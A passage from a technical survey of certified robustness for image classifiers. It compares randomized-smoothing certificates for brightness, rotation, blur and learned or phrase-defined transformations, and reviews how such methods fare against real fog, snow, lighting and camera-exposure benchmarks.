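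The program can cover a whole rectangle of values by checking a slightly stricter version of this condition at only two corners. But each extra parameter uses up part of the margin. If both noise widths are 0.4, certifying brightness changes of up to 0.4 requires 84% of the votes, and certifying them together with values of k up to 0.4 in either direction requires about 99%.

### The haze inside the certified range

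Li and colleagues describe their range as ±40% for both c and b in the formula (1 + c)·x + b. White haze at a single distance, with transmission t, corresponds to c = t − 1 and b = 1 − t, so the range appears to include all such haze with t ≥ 0.6.

The proof, however, uses e^k·(x + b), in which the contrast factor also multiplies b. White haze then needs b = (1 − t)/t, which is below 0.4 only when t is above about 0.72. At a visibility of 1 km, t = 0.72 corresponds to the haze in front of an object 110 metres away, compared with 170 metres for t = 0.6.

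The proof leaves out clipping, so it does not cover over-exposed pictures as a camera would record them. It suits haze better, because a mixture of scene and airlight always stays between 0 and 1 and needs no clipping. Li and colleagues suggest treating the two clipping limits as extra parameters but did not test this.

### Sampling angles and bounding the gaps

Rotation is not resolvable: two rotations in a row don't give exactly the same picture as one rotation by the total angle, because each rotation interpolates the pixels again. Li and colleagues therefore return to pixel noise. They rotate the picture to evenly spaced angles and, at each angle, take a vote over noisy copies, which gives an L2 radius within which the label is guaranteed not to change. If every picture at an angle in between lies within that radius of a sampled one, the guarantee covers the whole range of angles.

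To bound the distances in between, the program computes the picture at n finer angles in each gap and measures its squared L2 distance to the nearest sampled picture. Between two finer angles, a Lipschitz constant L limits how much the squared distance can grow. For a range of total width W, it is at most

(average at the two finer angles) + L·W / ((N − 1)(n − 1)).

L is a sum over all pixels. Each pixel contributes in proportion to its distance from the centre, the largest difference between neighbouring values along its path, and the largest value on that path. A flat area such as a clear sky therefore adds little, while detail near the edge of the picture adds a lot. The program blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture, about a fifth of its area, because pixel values would otherwise jump as the corners rotate in and out of view.

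The two levels of sampling save a lot of time because comparing two pictures is much faster than taking a vote, and the program takes votes only at the sampled angles, not at the finer angles between them. On CIFAR-10, 556 sampled angles with 200 finer angles in each gap took under two seconds on average. The program divides the 0.1% chance of error among all the sampled angles and stops at the first one that fails.

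### What the certificates cost on ImageNet

The table shows Li and colleagues' results on 500 ImageNet pictures. "After search" means the label stayed correct under every change their best search tried. The ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 74.4% of the clear pictures.

| Change | Ordinary network, after search | Smoothed, clear pictures | Smoothed, after search | Smoothed, certified | Seconds per picture |
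|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 18.4% | 72.2% | 70.4% | 70.0% | 45 |
| Brightness and contrast ±40% | 0.0% | 72.2% | 68.4% | 61.4% | 326 |
| Blur, width up to 6 pixels | 8.2% | 59.2% | 52.6% | 51.6% | 46 |
| Rotation ±30° | 37.0% | 46.2% | 37.8% | 30.4% | 2,358 |
| Scaling ±30% | 49.8% | 50.8% | 36.4% | 26.4% | 1,201 |
| Rotation ±30° and brightness ±20% | 21.2% | 45.8% | 36.8% | 26.8% | 2,476 |
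| Blur, shift, brightness and contrast | 4.0% | 61.6% | 47.4% | 32.8% | 238 |

For brightness, the guarantee lowered accuracy on clear pictures by only about two points, and just two of the 500 pictures withstood the search without getting a certificate. At ±50%, which is beyond the intended range, 69.6% of the pictures still had a certificate, while the ordinary network was down to 5.2% under the search. These results are partly due to training, since the base classifier learned from randomly brightened pictures and was penalized for giving different answers to different versions of the same picture.

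Smoothing is a much worse tradeoff for rotation and scaling, where it lowered accuracy on clear pictures by 28 and 24 points, respectively. The ordinary network did about as well as the smoothed one under the rotation search and 13 points better under the scaling search. Li and colleagues attribute this to single rotations and scalings being weak attacks and to certification reducing accuracy. The ordinary network's 49.8% under the scaling search is only an upper limit, but a hundred draws over a single parameter miss few failures. If a camera's images vary only in scale, its operator would probably get more correct labels without the certificate.

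Adding brightness changes of up to 20% to the rotation reverses the result. The ordinary network then falls to 21.2%, below the 26.8% that the smoothed classifier is guaranteed to reach.

Most of the loss under rotation comes from the pixel noise, which has a width of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Halving the width to 0.25 raised accuracy on clear pictures from 46.2% to 55.6% but cut the certified share from 30.4% to 9.8%, because the safe radius around each sampled angle shrank. Doubling the width to 1 lowered both accuracy and the certified share.

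On small pictures, sampling has less of an advantage over bounding every pixel. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, Li and colleagues certified 70.6% of the pictures, against 65% for Super-DeepG, but their network was also more accurate on clear pictures, at 83.2% against 74%. Of the pictures labelled correctly, Li and colleagues certified 85% and Super-DeepG 88%, a difference that could easily be chance. Sampling's strength is that it can use a better network and handle full-size photographs.

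### A vote inside a vote

Fischer and colleagues deal with the interpolation error in a different way. Their outer vote uses random rotations, so that the certified radius is an angle. Each rotated copy then goes to an inner vote with pixel noise. If the picture arrives already turned by γ and the program turns it by a random β, the result differs from a single rotation by

T_β(T_γ(x)) − T_(β+γ)(x),

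where T_β(x) is the picture x turned by β. Suppose the inner vote is safe within an L2 radius E that is at least as long as this error. It then returns the same label for both pictures, and rotation behaves as if it were additive. E may be too small for a share ρ of the random rotations, as long as the formula for r uses pA − ρ and pB + ρ.

Finding E is the hard part. The strictest version calculates it from the input image alone, by working out which originals could have produced that image. Fischer and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, each rotated by up to 10° at the angle that most misled the base network. The smoothed classifier labelled 82% of them correctly. For 81%, they could prove, without using the unrotated original, that it would get the same label. The rotation certificates in *TSS* do not provide this guarantee because they start from a known test image.

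On ImageNet, calculating E took too much computation, so Fischer and colleagues estimated it by trying ten random rotations at a time. They certified 16% of the pictures for rotations of up to 30°, but only against an attacker who also picks the worst of ten random angles. The 30.4% in *TSS* holds for every angle. When Fischer and colleagues reduced the task to ten broad categories, the certified share rose to 50%, even with a larger E and fewer random rotations. They concluded that the base network's ability to withstand noise limits the result more than the size of the pictures does.

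They also tried the outer vote without the inner one, which gives no guarantee. An ImageNet network with no special training classified 76% of clear pictures correctly, and 56% after a search for the worst of 100 rotations. A vote over 1,000 random rotations brought accuracy on the rotated pictures back to 76%. This was an easy test, because the search chose rotations to mislead the network, not the vote. Still, the result supports the view that voting over angles reduces accuracy only a little and that most of the loss comes from the pixel noise needed for the proof.

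### A trained network in place of the formula

Zoom blur, which imitates fast movement towards the scene, and pixelation are not resolvable, and many such effects have no short formula from which to calculate a bound. *GSmooth* replaces the missing formula with a surrogate, a second neural network that learns to imitate the transformation from examples. The surrogate has the form

τ(θ, x) = H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)).

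In the surrogate, F₂ turns the picture into a list of numbers and F₁ turns the parameter θ into a list of the same length. The surrogate adds the two lists, and H turns the sum back into a picture.

That does not quite make the transformation additive, because a second change starts from the finished picture, and F₂ may turn this picture into a different list from the sum that produced it. The method covers the mismatch with a second kind of noise, of width σ₂, on the internal list. With noise of width σ₁ on the parameter itself, the radius is

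r = (1 / 2M) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)), where M = max √(1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂²).

D measures the mismatch between how fast the first change moves the list for the second pass and how fast the second change does. If D is 0, the formula is the same as before. With σ₁ = 0.3, σ₂ = 0.1 and 99% of the votes, raising D from 0 to 0.5 lowers r from 0.70 to 0.39.

The experiments covered digits and small colour pictures. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10. "After search" again means accuracy under the worst changes a search could find.

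| Change | Ordinary network, after search | Smoothed, after search | Smoothed, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotational blur | 33.1% | 45.0% | 39.7% |
| Defocus blur | 16.6% | 25.5% | 25.0% |
| Pixelation | 38.2% | 49.2% | 45.3% |

The method also certified 44.6% of the pictures for zoom blur. No earlier method in the comparison could certify any of these four effects. For ordinary rotation of up to 10°, the method certified 65.6%, five percentage points less than *TSS*, which uses a bound tailored to rotation.

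How reliable a certificate for the surrogate is depends on how closely the surrogate imitates the real transformation. A further theorem shows that if the surrogate's picture is always within an L2 distance ε of the real one, the radius for the real transformation is more than r·(1 − A·ε), where A depends on the surrogate and not on the classifier. For a strict guarantee, ε must hold for every parameter value in the range, including untested ones, so an average error on test pictures is not enough. The same applies to M, which is a maximum over the whole range.

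The first illustration in the *GSmooth* paper shows a certificate for snow, but the paper's results include no certificates for snow, frost or fog. A surrogate for zoom blur needs only one parameter, while a surrogate for snow would also need parameters for where the flakes fall.

### Rates of change and rates of failure

*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) bounds how fast the smoothed classifier's score can change as the parameters of a resolvable transformation change. The same procedure handles combinations of effects such as blur, shifts and gamma correction, with results on ImageNet comparable to those of earlier methods.

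*CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2022) gives a weaker guarantee for a wider range of changes. It uses a statistical inequality to bound the probability that a classifier fails when the parameters of a transformation are random. For example, it might guarantee that at most one in 10,000 random rotations of a picture changes its label. This is useful to an operator who knows how often each condition occurs, but it does not certify the whole set of transformations, because some angles may still change the label.

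### A certified classifier in fog and snow

Li and colleagues also tested one of their classifiers on ImageNet-C. This classifier was certified against a combination of blur, shifts, and changes in brightness and contrast. They used 500 pictures for each of 19 corruptions, all at the highest severity.

| Corruption | Ordinary network | AugMix | Certified classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 24.0% | 22.2% | 18.0% |
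| Snow | 16.0% | 22.6% | 13.8% |
| Frost | 21.6% | 24.8% | 22.6% |
| Brightness | 56.8% | 56.6% | 35.8% |
| Contrast | 4.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 11.2% | 15.2% | 33.0% |
| Pixelation | 19.6% | 39.2% | 55.6% |
| Average of all 19 | 18.3% | 25.7% | 21.9% |

On average, the certified classifier did better than the ordinary network, but all the advantage came from noise, blur and the digital corruptions. It did worse in fog, and the differences for snow and frost are small enough to be chance. Its accuracy on brightened pictures was 21 points lower, although brightness was one of the changes it had guarantees for.

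None of this contradicts the certificates, which cover brightness and contrast changes of up to 20%. The benchmark adds 0.5 to the brightness and clips the result, and its fog is dense and patchy. Li and colleagues suspect that the corruptions are too severe even for people to recognise the pictures. That may be true for contrast, but the ordinary network still labelled more than half of the brightened pictures correctly. A more likely cause is that the certified classifier was already less accurate on clear pictures, at 61.6% against the ordinary network's 74.4%, and that its training did not prepare it for clipping.

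### Errors, running time and the classifier that the proof is about

The small chance of a false certificate is the most common objection and the easiest to answer. A user can reduce that chance from one in a thousand to one in a million with the same 100,000 copies, and the largest possible radius shrinks only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. Software mistakes are harder to rule out, and no formula accounts for them. Fischer and colleagues corrected their published results after members of the *TSS* team pointed out a programming error, and Li and colleagues thank another researcher for finding one in the first version of their program.

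Computing time is a more serious obstacle for rotation. Certifying one picture takes 2,358 seconds, so the 500 test pictures would take almost two weeks on the single graphics processor that Li and colleagues used. Certifying them for brightness takes about six hours. Newer processors would shorten both times, and the sampling is easy to divide among many machines.

The classifier must repeat the random sampling for every picture, because the guarantee holds only for the smoothed classifier, not for the base network alone. In the test by Fischer and colleagues, a vote over 1,000 rotations took 5.4 seconds per ImageNet picture. Rotating the pictures took most of that time, so faster image processing would help, but the method was far too slow for live video.

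In practice, the vote is also only a sample of the ideal vote that the proof describes. Near the edge of the certified range, the guaranteed majority can be very small. In the brightness example, where r is 0.70, a picture brightened by 0.69 is guaranteed to keep at least about 51% of the ideal vote. If the true majority is that small and every other vote goes to the same wrong label, a sample of 1,000 copies would return the wrong label about one time in four. An operator can avoid this by requiring a clear majority before accepting an answer, but some pictures will then be left without a label.

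## Transformation sets learned from images or defined by words

Every guarantee so far covers a transformation that a program can already carry out. Even the surrogate networks in *GSmooth* approximate a known effect at known settings. Many real changes, however, are available only as examples, such as photographs of one room under different lamps. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, used such examples to define the transformation set.

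They trained a generator, a neural network that takes a clean picture x and a list of numbers z, called a code, and returns an altered picture g(x, z). The set contains everything the generator can produce from codes up to a fixed length ε:

{ g(x, z) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

The code plays the same role as an angle or a fog density, except that nobody decides in advance what its numbers mean. Because the codes form a norm ball, methods built for norm balls still work if they alter the code instead of the pixels. This ball also has far fewer dimensions than one around a picture. In a lighting experiment, a code had 256 numbers, while a picture had 70,125.

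### How a generator learns from pairs

Training uses pairs of pictures, one clean and one altered, and three networks. An encoder takes both pictures and outputs a range of codes, described by bell curves. The generator rebuilds the altered picture from the clean one and a code drawn from that range. A third network predicts the range from the clean picture alone. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt picture and mismatch between the two ranges. The mismatch penalty keeps the codes close together, so they fit in a ball of moderate size. Wong and Kolter measured each code's distance from the predicted centre and set ε to the largest distance in a separate set of pairs.

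They require two properties of a learned set. The "necessary subset" property is that for a real altered picture x̃, the set contains some picture x′ with

d(x′, x̃) < δ,

where d is a distance such as the mean squared difference between pixel values. A worst-case guarantee needs this property, because a proof over a set that lacks anything like real snow is no use in snow. The "sufficient likelihood" property is that x̃ has a high enough probability when the program draws codes at random. This matters for training, where random samples should resemble what a camera will record.

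Wong and Kolter proved that a low training loss implies both properties, and that δ shrinks to zero as training approaches perfection. They add that networks of this kind may never reach that limit in practice.

Neither property restricts what else the set contains. They illustrate this with an error function that has a narrow spike. As the spike grows taller and thinner, the function's average falls towards zero while its maximum rises without limit. Similarly, a generator can be accurate for almost every code but produce something far from any real alteration for a few, and a search for the worst case will tend to find those few.

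### Learned corruptions on CIFAR-10

For their main classification experiment, Wong and Kolter used the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C at its highest severity, without the three types of noise. The remaining twelve corruptions, including snow, frost and fog, produced 600,000 altered training pictures. On test pictures, the closest match in the learned set had an average mean squared error of 0.005.

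They then trained classifiers in several ways. The table shows accuracy on the twelve corruptions, on three corruptions absent from training (Gaussian blur, spatter and stronger colours), and with the worst code found within each of three radii.

| Training pictures | Twelve corruptions | Three unseen corruptions | Worst code, radius 2.7 | Worst code, radius 3.9 | Worst code, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
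| Clean only | 67.0% | 68.1% | 20.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| AugMix | 68.8% | 82.9% | 39.5% | 34.4% | 16.8% |
| The corrupted pictures | 87.7% | 85.0% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random output of the generator | 90.5% | 89.6% | 68.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Worst output of the generator | 90.3% | 89.9% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

The paper's text compares 66% for worst-case training at radius 3.9 to 17.8% for plain augmentation with the corrupted pictures. But its results table lists 37.2% for plain augmentation at that radius and 17.8% at radius 10.2. Worst-case training therefore leads by 29 points at radius 3.9 and 38 points at 10.2.

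The methods in the last two rows also have an advantage in those columns, because the search used the same generator that supplied their training pictures. Wong and Kolter call it unsurprising that the other methods do worse. The first two columns are a fairer test because their pictures come from the benchmark's own programs. Training with the generator raised accuracy in these columns by about 3 points on familiar corruptions and 5 on unfamiliar ones, and training on its random outputs worked as well as training on its worst-case outputs.

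The radii correspond to the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of code length. Code length varies by corruption, so a radius can exclude some types entirely. A radius of 5 includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but no snow, frost or fog. The 66.1% at radius 3.9 therefore applies to mild blur and compression, and only the last column can include any snow, frost or fog.

The same limit applies to the certificates. Wong and Kolter smoothed over codes by drawing random ones and having the classifier vote on the pictures generated from them. Their best certified accuracy was 39.4% at radius 3.9 and zero at radius 10.2. Certifying a radius of 10.2 requires noise so wide that a typical random code has a length of about 23, close to the edge of the set at 28. No picture received a certificate large enough to cover snow, frost or fog.

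These certificates are also difficult to use in practice. The proof compares votes over g(x, z) for different codes z but always for the same clean picture x, and a camera in fog captures only the foggy picture. As with rotation, altering the foggy picture again does not necessarily give the same result as altering x once.

### Learned lighting from real photographs

A program generated the corruptions in the CIFAR-10 experiment. For lighting, Wong and Kolter used photographs of about a thousand scenes, each taken under 25 different lighting conditions. This experiment therefore provides evidence about sets learned from real image changes, which the CIFAR-10 experiment cannot. The average approximation error on new scenes was 0.006. The task was segmentation, which is harder than classification. The network labels every pixel, here with a material such as fabric, plastic or paper.

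| Training pictures | Real lighting changes | Worst code, radius 7.35 | Worst code, radius 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed lighting direction | 37.2% | 26.3% | 14.9% |
| All the photographs | 45.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| Random output of the generator | 41.5% | 35.5% | 24.7% |
| Worst output of the generator | 41.7% | 39.4% | 35.4% |

Training on the generator's worst output gave results 8 points better than training on the photographs under the worst code in the full set, but 3.5 points worse under ordinary changes of light. An operator who expects typical lighting would therefore do better with the photographs alone. The two methods differ by 1.4 points at radius 7.35, which covers half of the lighting changes.

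Some of the difference at radius 17 may come from images that no longer show what they should, since Wong and Kolter observed that the search at the full radius was starting to add dark shadows that hid objects. This can happen when a set's properties do not limit which images it contains. Wong and Kolter's smoothed network was 30.7% accurate under lighting changes, and 12.4% of pixels were both correct and certified at radius 7.35.

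### Model-based training and snow on traffic signs

Matching pairs of clear and snowy photographs are hard to collect, because cars move and the light changes between the two shots. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) avoids the need for pairs by training a generator on two separate collections, such as signs in clear weather and other signs in snow. The generator is a style-transfer network, which separates what a picture shows from how it looks. Training adjusts it until the pictures it makes from clear ones and random codes resemble the snowy collection as a whole. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), restates this work.

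With the generator G finished, they train the classifier's weights w to solve

min over w of the average of [ max over z of ℓ(G(x, z), y; w) ],

where ℓ is again the penalty for a wrong answer. In words, the classifier should do well on the worst snow that the generator can add to each picture. Robey describes three approximations. One tries a few random codes and keeps the worst, another follows the slope of the penalty towards worse codes, and a third trains on all the random codes.

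The traffic-sign benchmark CURE-TSR has snow at six levels, from 0 (none) to 5. In the thesis, the generator and the classifiers learned from levels 0 and 1, and Robey tested the classifiers on levels 2 to 5. All did well at level 2. By level 5, accuracy had dropped by 20 to 25% for the model-based classifiers and by nearly 40% for those trained ordinarily or against small pixel changes. The gap at level 5 averaged close to 15%. The 2020 paper's generator turned level 0 into level 2, and its tests used levels 3 to 5, so its figures are not interchangeable with these.

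The baselines had the same light snow in their training pictures, so the gain must come from how the generator used it. But neither baseline used a general augmentation recipe such as AugMix, which might have achieved part of the gain without a generator. Searching for the worst snow seems to matter little. Choosing the worst of ten random codes was generally no better than taking a single random code, which involves no search. Following the slope often did worse. In a test with high-contrast house numbers, it reached 40.7%, against 60.2% with one random code.

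The advantage was smaller for other changes. It was 5 to 10 points at the highest levels of haze, shadow and lost colour, and modest in rain. A generator trained on one set of pictures can also help with another. One that had learned brightness changes from German signs raised accuracy on darkened CURE-TSR signs from 47.6% to 73.0%, using one random code per picture. The same procedure made almost no difference on over-exposed signs (65.9% against 66.0%).

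Model-based training reduces the number of errors found in testing but does not guarantee robustness. A later chapter of the thesis covers certificates for shifts of this kind.

### Certificates along a path of codes

A proof becomes much simpler if it covers a line of codes instead of a ball. Suppose z₀ is the code of a picture in clear weather and z₁ the code of a snowy version. Every point between them,

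z(t) = (1 − t)·z₀ + t·z₁, for t from 0 to 1,

is also a code, and the generator turns it into a picture with an intermediate amount of snow. The pictures follow a curved path, which avoids the double exposures that come from averaging pixels.

Attaching the classifier to the generator's output makes one longer network whose input is the straight line of codes. If both parts consist of ReLU units, the exact method of Sotoudeh and Thakur can divide the line into pieces on which the scores change at a constant rate. For example, if the margin falls from 0.4 at t = 0.3 to −0.1 at t = 0.5 within one piece, it reaches zero at t = 0.46. If the margin was positive on all earlier pieces, the label is guaranteed not to change before t = 0.46.

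Two methods, ApproxLine (2021) and GCERT (2023), build on this idea to certify robustness to changes that no formula describes, such as those in weather or facial features. Their main practical drawback is the generator, which needs many training pictures of each change from the same kind of scene, according to *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026). Each certificate also covers only one path. It does not cover snow that falls in a different pattern, because the code for that snow lies off the path.

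Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, instead used smoothing to cover a ball of codes around each picture, and compared two kinds of classifier on birds and everyday objects. They added noise to the code and computed the certified radius with the usual formula. They also certified how many named attributes of an object could flip before the label changed. All their test pictures came from the generator, and they kept only those on which both classifiers agreed, using the shared answer as the correct label. This controls the comparison, but the certificates show consistency rather than correctness, and Zhang and colleagues claim no guarantee beyond the generator's pictures.

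### A change defined by two phrases

Yang and colleagues' method, from June 2026, does not use a generator. It works for CLIP-type models, which match unit-length embeddings of pictures and phrases. Because such a model already relates words to pictures, a pair of phrases can specify a change even when nobody has collected examples of it.

In their main illustration, the picture shows gyoza, a kind of dumpling. The starting phrase is "a photo of a gyoza" and the target is "a photo of triangular gyoza". The embeddings of the two phrases, u₁ and u₂, span a flat plane within the space of all embeddings. The method splits the picture's embedding into a part that lies in this plane and a part z⊥ at right angles to it. It then rotates the part in the plane towards the target phrase and leaves the other part alone:

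γ(φ) = r·(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z⊥.

Here r is the length of the part in the plane, e₁ equals u₁, and e₂ is the direction in the plane perpendicular to e₁. The result always has length 1, so it remains a valid embedding. The rotation starts at the picture's angle and ends at the angle of the target phrase, or of a reference photograph if one is available.

The last step finds where the label changes. A label's score is the similarity between γ(φ) and that label's phrase, so the margin between any two labels has the form

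m(φ) = A·cos φ + B·sin φ + C,

with three numbers that the program can calculate directly. An equation of this type has an exact solution. If m(φ) = 0.03·cos φ − 0.04·sin φ + 0.01, for example, the margin is 0.04 at 0° and reaches zero at 48.4°. The program solves the equation for every pair of labels, sorts the solutions, and checks the label once in each interval between them. With 101 dishes there are 5,050 pairs and at most two solutions per pair in a full turn, so the calculation is light. It needs no sampling and leaves nothing undecided.

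On a scale from 0 (the original picture) to 1 (the target phrase), the label stays "gyoza" up to 0.77 and then becomes "samosa". For "a soft photo of gyoza", the label changes to "dumplings" at 0.63, and for "gyoza on a plate" it never changes.

The figure of 0.77 is exact, but it measures an angle between embeddings, which no one can measure on a real dumpling. A fog density, by contrast, corresponds to a visibility in metres. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that words such as "big" have no objective scale. It is unclear whether the change to "samosa" is an error. The dataset pictures closest to the end of the path were samosas, so the rotation may have turned a triangular gyoza into a different dish, which would make the new label correct.

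### How closely the path follows real pictures

Yang and colleagues allow for a mismatch between words and pictures with an error budget δ. If the embedding of the real altered picture lies within a distance δ of γ(φ), its label is the same as long as the margin over every other label c′ satisfies

m(φ) > δ·‖u_c − u_c′‖,

where u_c and u_c′ are the embeddings of the two labels' phrases. Suppose the phrases in the numerical example are 0.5 apart and δ is 0.02. The margin must then exceed 0.01, and the certified range shrinks from 48.4° to 36.9°.

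This argument is sound for any δ that someone can justify. Yang and colleagues left the choice of δ to the user and considered estimating it from real alterations beyond the scope of their work. They formally assume that every matching picture and phrase lie within δ of each other, which would make the bound useless for ordinary CLIP models. The margin can never exceed ‖u_c − u_c′‖, so nothing passes once δ reaches 1, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.5. A photograph and a fitting caption usually have a similarity closer to 0.3, which puts them more than 1 apart. The relevant distance may be much smaller, because the rotation starts from the picture's own embedding rather than from a phrase, but someone would have to measure it.

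They tested the path against sequences of pictures that show a gradual change. For each sequence, they fitted a curve through the embeddings, calculated the share of the curve on which the label stayed the same, and compared it with the share on the path built from the phrases. The table gives the average difference for some of the sequences of real photographs. The baseline is Sotoudeh and Thakur's exact method, applied to a straight line between the first and last picture.

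| Pictures and change | Straight line between pictures | Two phrases | Phrases with a reference picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures, lighting | 11.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Food, lighting | 7.4% | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| Human actions, lighting | 7.9% | 7.3% | 2.9% |
| Cars, colour | 32.8% | 11.3% | 6.2% |
| Aircraft, viewpoint | 31.9% | 26.8% | 27.4% |
| Aircraft, background | 13.0% | 14.9% | 11.0% |

For colour changes in cars, the phrases gave a clearly better path than the straight line. For lighting, the gain was small in two of the three cases. The zeros for textures are weak evidence, because a difference of zero can mean that the label never changed on either path. Aircraft seen from different angles remained more than 26 points off.

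The test is also partly circular. Yang and colleagues used the same type of model to rank the real photographs by similarity to the phrases, then picked representative ones by hand. A sequence chosen this way is more likely to agree with a path built from those phrases. None of the reported comparisons involved snow, fog or rain.

### Generated snow and real snow

The main objection to all these certificates is that the proof covers what a generator or an embedding produces, while the operator wants to know how snow affects a camera. For a learned set, Wong and Kolter's approximation error can measure this difference. They concede that such a set lacks the mathematical rigour of a formula, but answer that it can be checked on pictures not used to train the generator.

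An error of 0.005 sounds negligible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it amounts to a typical difference of √0.005 ≈ 0.07 per number, or 18 steps of 1/255. Over a whole CIFAR-10 picture, the L2 distance is

√(0.005 × 3,072) ≈ 3.9.

A certificate for the generated picture would extend to the real one only if the classifier were also stable within that distance of every picture in the set. That distance is about nine times the L2 radius of 0.435 used for Salman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 certificates. The error of 0.005 is also only an average, and a guarantee must cover the largest error, which is probably higher for snow than for blur because the flakes are placed randomly.

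Formulas have a similar gap, since no real fog has exactly one density and one distance. But anyone can read a formula and see what it omits, whereas a generator's omissions show up only in tests. These errors would undermine a proof, but an imperfect generator can still be useful for training. Robey saved copies of one generator at different stages of its training and used each to train a classifier for high-contrast house numbers. The earliest copy produced noise and gave no benefit, and later copies gave better classifiers.

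Some researchers do not aim for physical accuracy. In *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026) took a vote over generated views of military vehicles in radar images. With ten views, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 90.0% to 94.7%. They say their generator should match the distribution of real images, not closely model the physics of radar, and offer the vote as a practical defence without a certificate. Yang and colleagues warn against reading their own certificates as guarantees for arbitrary real changes or for safety-critical use.

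Researchers have largely not measured how closely learned snow matches real snow. Wong and Kolter's generator learned snow from the benchmark's drawing program. The snow in CURE-TSR is almost certainly artificial too, because the dataset shows the same photograph at all six levels, which a camera could hardly record outdoors. Learning from unpaired collections allows the use of real snowfall photographs, but leaves no matching picture to measure the error against. The lighting experiment had both real photographs and matching pairs, because a camera can stay still while someone changes the light.

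## Real weather and damaged cameras

Simulated snow in a benchmark can be useful even if it looks nothing like real snow, as long as the classifiers that handle it well also handle real snow well. Researchers can test this by running many classifiers on the altered pictures and on photographs of real snow, and checking whether the same ones do well on both.

### Altered pictures and new photographs

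In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. These included 38 types of corruption, including all of those in ImageNet-C, and seven sets of unaltered photographs. One set was ImageNetV2, a new test set collected in the same way as the original ImageNet test photographs.

Like the mean corruption error, accuracy on new photographs partly reflects accuracy on ordinary pictures. To remove this effect, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve β to 78 standard classifiers, which predicts accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the ordinary test pictures. A classifier's effective robustness is what remains:

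ρ = accuracy on new photographs − β(accuracy on ordinary pictures).

If classifiers that score 76% on ordinary pictures typically score 64% on the new pictures, a classifier that scores 76% and 66% has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points.

The correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. For attacks within a norm ball, it was −0.05. Several classifiers had large gains on the altered pictures but none on the new photographs. Only training on much more data helped on several collections, and the gains were small. At best, it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

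This is weak evidence about weather, because ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs that differ from the originals only in subtle ways. The more accurate classifiers had an effective robustness of at most about 2 points on it, so there was little for a corruption score to predict. But on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renderings of objects, a network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Training on altered pictures can therefore help with some natural changes, but an average over many corruptions doesn't show which ones.

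### Real lamps and real camera settings

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, tested real changes of light by displaying 2,000 pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographing them with the ceiling lamps on and off, using many combinations of sensor sensitivity, shutter speed and lens opening. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. A photograph taken with too little light differs from one darkened by a formula, because the sensor never recorded the missing detail and high sensitivity adds noise.

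They then retrained a ResNet-50 on several mixtures of pictures and tested it on 200 categories.

| Training pictures | Clear pictures | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped, resized and flipped only | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| With colour changes, AugMix and DeepAugment | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Half replaced by ImageNet-ES photographs | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Both | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

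AugMix and DeepAugment raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by about six points but did not improve it under real changes in light and exposure. Training on the real photographs improved accuracy under those changes but not on ImageNet-C. Part of that gain may come from familiarity with the camera and room, which were the same in the training and test photographs.

Another result in the same paper favours the synthetic recipes. A ready-made ResNet-50 originally trained with AugMix and DeepAugment scored 61.4% across all the manual camera settings, against 50.2% for an ordinary one. However, Baek and colleagues list the first model as also trained on a larger version of ImageNet, so the recipes may not account for the whole difference. Together, the two results don't settle whether training a network with these recipes from the start helps with real light.

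A screen gives off its own light, so the lamps in a room affect it less than they affect most objects. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore photographed printed pictures under six lighting arrangements. With the camera on automatic exposure, the average accuracy of twelve networks was 34.2%, compared with 90.7% on the original pictures. The largest DINOv2 model fell from 94.7% to 62.8%. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, synthetic brightness changes had lowered the same model's ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point.

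When the researchers used the single manual setting that worked best overall, average accuracy rose to 58.3% on the same prints under the same lamps, so the camera's automatic exposure had caused at least 24 points of the drop. Photographing a print also loses some detail in any light, but this cannot explain most of the drop. Automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures that look good to people, and the photographs that the networks labelled most accurately sometimes looked far too bright or too dark to a person.

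### Fog, night, rain and snow on the road

The best evidence on weather comes from driving. For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) drove around Switzerland with a camera and selected 4,006 pictures, about a thousand each in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. They kept only stretches where the condition was intense, so the results apply to severe conditions. Each picture is paired with one of the same place by day in clear weather. People used the paired picture and the surrounding video to label areas that the weather had hidden, which took 3.3 hours per picture.

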